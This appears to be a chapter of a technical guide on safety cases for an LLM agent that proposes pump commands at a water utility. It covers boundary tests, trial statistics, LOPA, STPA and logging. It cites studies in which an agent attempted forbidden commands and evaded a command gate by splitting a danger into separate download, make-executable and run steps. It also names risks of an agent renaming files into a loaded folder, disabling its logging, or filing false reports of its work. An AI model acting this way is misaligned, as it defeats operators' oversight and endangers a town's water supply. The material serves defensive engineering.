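In safety engineering, a defeater is a fact that would undo a claim. *Automating Quality Assessment with NLP of LLM-Generated Defeaters* (2026) describes eliminative argumentation, which builds confidence by looking for defeaters and removing them. If a safety case lists no defeaters, probably nobody looked for them. At Riverside, the agent's permission to write to SCADA's nightly setpoint folder was a defeater until the engineer removed it. A failed attempt to save a file there now supports the write-path claim.

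A utility can draft its safety case before it buys anything. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) includes an example for a coding agent at a company called RobotCorp. The claim in the example is that the company could argue the agent is safe to deploy once it has built certain controls and the evidence meets its objectives, not that the agent is safe to deploy now. A small utility could use a draft like this to see how much testing it is committing to.

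The Riverside claim is narrow enough that it still holds if an operator reviews and approves a command that bursts the main. It does not cover whether the agent's proposals are acceptable, which Misra and colleagues address with ADMITBench.

### Tests that try to break the boundary

Zhao (2026), in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, distinguishes fault-finding tests, which concentrate on difficult and suspicious inputs, from acceptance tests, which copy ordinary use to estimate how often a system will fail. The number of faults found is a poor measure of the failure rate. In a study of nine large IBM products, about a third of the faults each caused a failure only once in roughly 5,000 years of use. Removing 100 such faults prevents 0.02 failures a year, whereas removing one fault that causes a failure every five years prevents 0.2.

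A utility needs both kinds of test. It should start with fault-finding, because one breach is enough to defeat the claim.

| Test | What the tester does | Required result |
|---|---|---|
| Writes from the agent's account | Logs in as the agent and tries to write to the PLC, the SCADA server and every shared folder | Nothing changes outside the agent's own folder |
| Malformed messages | Sends thousands of damaged copies of valid commands | The PLC receives no write |
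| Swapped asset names | Exchanges the addresses of Riverside's P-1 and Hilltop's P-1 in a copy of the tag list | Neither PLC receives a write, because the station number is wrong |
| Altered units | Makes LT-201 report centimetres while the tag list still gives percent, and lets the level change | The checker suspends proposals |
| Stale approvals | Submits a used approval, an expired one, and a current one after V-1 has closed | The PLC receives no write |
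| Loss of the checker | Stops the checker while an approved command is waiting, then restarts it after the approval has expired | The PLC receives no write, and the operator gets an alarm |

Every batch should also contain valid, approved commands that must reach the PLC. Without them, an unplugged cable would pass nearly every test.

Testers should try sequences of actions as well as single ones. In *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action*, Taneja and Weber (2026) tested a gate, made by their employer Pheo, that classifies each command a coding agent tries to run. The gate recognised every dangerous command wrapped inside another command, but missed all three cases that split the danger into separate steps of downloading a file, making it executable and running it. An agent at Riverside could similarly save a harmless file and then rename it to match the one that SCADA loads at night.

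The agent also needs a realistic test environment, because a simulated pump that never responds to commands could make it look safer than it is. In an early version of Taneja and Weber's experiment, the agent attempted a forbidden kind of command in 4 of 54 tasks. In a later version, it did so in 23 of the 53 tasks in which it issued any command, and the gate stopped all 23. The rate probably rose mainly because the later version let permitted commands run. In a pilot where those commands didn't run, the agent used up its turns checking whether its tools worked. Other details of the experiment also changed, so the comparison is rough.

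### From the simulator to the live plant

CISA and its partners advise operators to test first on equipment built for that purpose, then on more realistic systems that include real hardware, and on the live plant only after enough testing elsewhere. For Riverside, this means testing in three stages.

An operator can test the boundary in simulation, using a virtual PLC and a model of the tank on an ordinary computer. Testers can send thousands of malformed messages overnight and let the simulated tank overflow. The virtual PLC may not match the real one's register order, connection limits or timing, so a clean result is not enough to show that the boundary holds on the real equipment.

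In a **hardware-in-the-loop** test, a real PLC of the same model runs Riverside's program but is wired to a computer that simulates LT-201 and the pump. This lets testers find out whether the PLC's write protection works and what happens if the checker stops halfway through a write.

In advisory mode on the live plant, the agent reads Riverside's real telemetry and makes proposals, but the checker's login can't write. Operators who agree with a proposal enter the command themselves. The only write test appropriate in this mode is to try writing from the agent's account to a spare register that the PLC's program ignores, with an operator standing by.

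Advisory mode also produces a record of realistic proposals. Testers can replay these on the test PLC with the approval missing, expired or belonging to another command, and count how often anything changes. Advisory mode never tests the final write to the real pump, so someone should be standing next to P-1 when the checker sends it the first commands.

### What 3,000 clean trials support

Suppose each replayed proposal has the same probability *p* of causing a breach, meaning a change at the PLC without a valid approval. The chance of seeing no breach in *n* independent trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%:

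(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 3 ÷ *n*

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. With 3,000 clean trials, the bound is 1 in 1,000. The true rate could be zero, but the trials can't rule out a rate as high as the bound at this confidence level.

*Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) multiplies the failure probability by the number of uses to get the expected number of failures. At 20 proposals a day, Riverside's agent makes 7,300 a year:

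7,300 × 0.001 = 7.3 breaches a year

An operator could therefore see thousands of clean trials and still have a breach every seven weeks. If every breach would otherwise cause harm, an independent interlock that fails once in 100 demands would reduce harmful breaches to about 0.07 a year, or one in 14 years. The interlock wouldn't make the breaches themselves rarer, so the claim about human review would still be false.

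One breach during the trials would raise the bound to about 1 in 630. In practice, engineers would fix the fault and restart the count, because the earlier trials tested different software.

There is far less published evidence from live runs. Joo and Kim report that no setpoint changed except through their safety layer during 14 runs. With no failures in 14 runs, the upper bound on the failure rate is still 19%, and no person approved individual commands in those runs.

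### Why the 3,000 may be worth much less

The bound holds only if the trials are independent and representative, and both conditions are hard to meet.

A deterministic checker gives the same answer to the same message, so sending one message 3,000 times amounts to a single trial. Small variations help only a little. Suppose the 3,000 trials consist of 30 scenarios with 100 variants each. Statisticians often estimate the equivalent number of independent trials as:

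effective trials = *n* ÷ (1 + (*m* − 1) × *r*)

Here *m* is the number of variants per scenario and *r* is the correlation between their results. If *r* is only 0.1, the 3,000 trials are equivalent to 3,000 ÷ 10.9 ≈ 275 independent trials. The bound then rises to about 1 in 92, or 80 breaches a year.

Repeating tests is more useful for the LLM because its answers vary. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026) found failures when models received the same prompt many times, and testing each prompt only a few times underestimated the risk. Zhao also cites a case in which changing a prompt's format, but not its meaning, changed a model's accuracy by up to 76 percentage points. Testers should therefore vary the wording of alarms and requests as well as repeat them.

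The trials have to represent how the utility will use the agent. Suppose 2% of proposals, or 146 a year, come in the days after a sensor replacement, but only 10 of the 3,000 trials cover this situation. Taneja and Weber calculate that ten clean trials can't rule out a failure rate of 25.9%, which would mean 38 breaches a year from this group alone. A representative sample would have included 60 such trials, and a careful tester would add more because the situation is risky.

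*More Agents, More Reliable?* (2026) describes how to plan such a sample. The assessor divides the inputs into classes of similar difficulty and uses a usage log to estimate how often each class occurs. For Riverside, the classes might be normal supply, sensor faults, maintenance and firefighting. If testers run extra trials in a rare class, they can re-weight the results by how often each class occurs in operation, as *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) proposes. A new agent has no usage log, which is another reason to keep it in advisory mode for a long period.

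Statistics of this kind offer little assurance against an attacker, because an attacker who finds one message that gets through will keep sending it, however rare it was in the trials.

A long record of approved commands can mislead too. Taneja and Weber point out that if reviewers have been rejecting the bad proposals, the clean record is evidence about the reviewers. A utility can't use it to show that the agent would be safe without them. Approved commands also rarely test the boundary, because the checker is supposed to let them through.

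### Layers of protection analysis

Layers of protection analysis (LOPA) is a method from the chemical industry for estimating how often a hazard will get past all of a plant's safeguards. Engineers choose one hazard, estimate how often the event that starts it occurs, multiply that frequency by each protection layer's probability of failing when needed, and compare the result with a target. They count a layer only if it works against that hazard, is independent of the starting event and the other layers, and has a failure rate that staff can verify.

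Suppose an unreviewed command stops P-1 and the tank runs dry. The trials give a starting frequency of 7.3 breaches a year, if we pessimistically assume that every breach is of this kind.

| Possible layer | Credit | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| An instruction in the agent's prompt | None | The agent's own mistake started the event |
| A second LLM that reviews commands | None | It may make the same mistake, and its failure rate isn't stable |
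| The command checker and human review | None | The event begins with their failure, so the 7.3 already includes it |
| Automatic start of P-2 by the PLC | None | The stray command went to the same PLC and may have changed P-2's starting level |
| Float switch in the supply well | None | It prevents dry running, which is a different hazard |
| Separate level switch wired to P-2's starter | Fails 1 time in 100 | It shares no sensor, software or network with the agent, and staff test it regularly |

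Only the level switch counts as protection, which leaves 0.073 dry tanks a year. That is 73 times too many if the utility will tolerate one in 1,000 years. To meet that limit by testing alone, the utility would need 73 × 3,000 = 219,000 trials without a failure. Running one a minute without a break would take five months, and the trials would still have to be independent and representative. Adding a second independent layer takes much less effort. For example, a mechanical valve could let in water from a neighbouring zone when the pressure drops. If it also fails once in 100 demands, the town loses its supply about once in 1,400 years.

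The LLM may well prevent some accidents, for instance by detecting a frozen sensor, but the operator should give it no credit for this when showing that the plant meets its safety target. The LLM's failure rate depends on the prompt, the data and the model version, and a false reading can mislead it just when the plant needs protection. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (2026) argues that testing alone can't give the necessary assurance, because nobody can list all the ways an LLM agent might fail.

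### When every component works as specified

LOPA is based on the assumption that harm begins when something fails, whereas systems-theoretic process analysis (STPA) also covers harm that arises while every component works as intended. According to *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026), STPA treats a system as a hierarchy of controllers and proceeds from losses to hazards, then to unsafe control actions, and finally to the constraints that would prevent them.

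*Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) applies STPA to a calendar agent. In its example, a user adds a medical appointment that clashes with a meeting. The agent moves the meeting and emails the other participants about the private appointment. The calendar and the email tool both work correctly, and the harm comes from their combination.

The rules that Riverside's checker applies to P-1 can cause a similar problem. The checker accepts speed changes only while the tank is between 40% and 85% full. Suppose an operator has approved running P-1 at 80% speed, where it delivers 30 L/s, and demand then rises to 45 L/s. The tank level falls by 18 percentage points an hour. At 39%, the agent proposes a higher speed and the operator approves it, but the checker rejects it because the level is too low. The PLC does nothing at this level either, because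 P-1 is already running. The tank would be empty in a little over two hours.

The agent diagnosed the problem correctly, the operator made the right decision, and the checker followed its rules. The mistake was in the rule against slowing the pump when the level is low, which also prevents speeding it up. The monitor that returns control to the PLC at 30% would save the supply, but the system would still get a perfect result on a fault-finding test that only looks for unauthorised writes.

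STPA finds such cases by asking four questions about each command:

| How a command can be unsafe | Example at Riverside |
|---|---|
| Nobody gives it when the plant needs it | The checker refuses to speed up P-1 at 39% |
| Someone gives it when it causes a hazard | An operator approves stopping P-1 while a technician has P-2 switched off |
| It comes too early, too late or in the wrong order | V-1 closes before P-1 stops |
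| It ends too soon or lasts too long | P-1 stays at 80% speed into the evening peak |

Each answer leads to a constraint, which for the first row might be "the checker must accept an approved increase in P-1's speed at any level below 85%". Doshi and colleagues want software outside the agent to enforce such constraints. They checked their own constraints in a formal model of the calendar agent, using a program that searches every possible sequence of steps up to a set length, but they have not yet built the enforcement software. STPA gives no failure rates. It also depends on people thinking of the right situations, so operators who know the station should take part in the analysis.

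### What reopens the safety case

Lee and colleagues point out that traditional safety cases assume the approved system stays the same, whereas the supplier of an LLM may update it without notice. The contract should therefore fix the model version. Other changes can also invalidate part of the evidence:

| Change | What it may invalidate | What to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| New model version or prompt | The mix of proposals, and so the representativeness of the trials | Agent trials in simulation, then advisory mode |
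| New tool or permission | The write-path claim | The trace of the agent's output and the write attempts from its account |
| New tag, unit, address or message format | The checker's view of the plant | The tests with malformed messages, swapped names and altered units |
| New pump, valve, sensor or PLC program | The checker's limits, LOPA and STPA | The hazard analyses, then the hardware tests |
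| New checker software | Nearly everything | All the boundary tests |

Fault-finding tests of an unchanged checker remain valid when the model is replaced, which is a practical advantage of keeping the two separate. But the recorded proposals become less useful. At 20 a day, 3,000 proposals take 150 days to collect. If the supplier replaces the model every 60 days, the utility never has more than 1,200 from one version, and the bound can't fall below 1 in 400.

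A utility should also reopen the safety case when people start using the agent differently, even if the software stays the same. For example, operators might begin to ask it about storms after a year of asking only about bearings. Zhao recommends light monitoring between full test campaigns, so a utility needn't repeat the full tests after each small update.

### What to log and monitor

An agent's own reports can't serve as a log, as the false ones at the air-handling plant showed. Du and colleagues want a structured record of every tool call, its arguments and its result. Riverside's checker already records proposals, check results and approvals. The log should add:

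- the model version, prompt version and schema fingerprint behind each proposal
- the readings that the agent and the operator saw, with their times
- how long each review took
- every write that reached the PLC, from a separate recorder on its network connection

The versions matter for investigations. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* found that hazards in AI-assisted safety tools included unlogged LLM calls and results that came from different model versions without anyone knowing.

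The agent shouldn't be able to edit the log. In Taneja and Weber's system, each record contains a digital fingerprint of the previous one and a signature made with the operator's key, so later edits are detectable. This doesn't stop an agent from switching off the logging program on its own machine, so the utility should keep the log on another machine, and the checker should refuse commands while it can't write to the log.

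The most useful check is to confirm each day that every write in the recorder's log matches either an operator's action in SCADA or an approved command from the checker. Changes made at the pump's local panel don't cross the network, so operators have to note them by hand. An unexplained write may be a breach, so the utility should suspend the agent's proposals until someone has explained it.

| Warning sign | Response |
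|---|---|
| A write at the PLC without a matching approval | Suspend proposals and reopen the safety case |
| A blocked write attempt from the agent's account | Suspend the agent's access and find out what it was trying to do |
| Refusals double within a week | Check for a faulty sensor, a changed tag or a new model version |
| Typical review time falls below 10 seconds | Reduce the number of proposals and talk to the operators |
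| The model version differs from the approved one | Return to advisory mode |

The doubling and the 10 seconds are starting points that a utility should adjust to its own records. CISA and its partners also advise owners to add AI failures to their incident response plans, including how to bypass or replace the AI system.

If breaches occur independently and at a constant rate, a year of monitoring without one gives a 95% upper bound of about three breaches a year, however many proposals the agent made. The bound falls to one a year only after three years without a breach and without changing the system.
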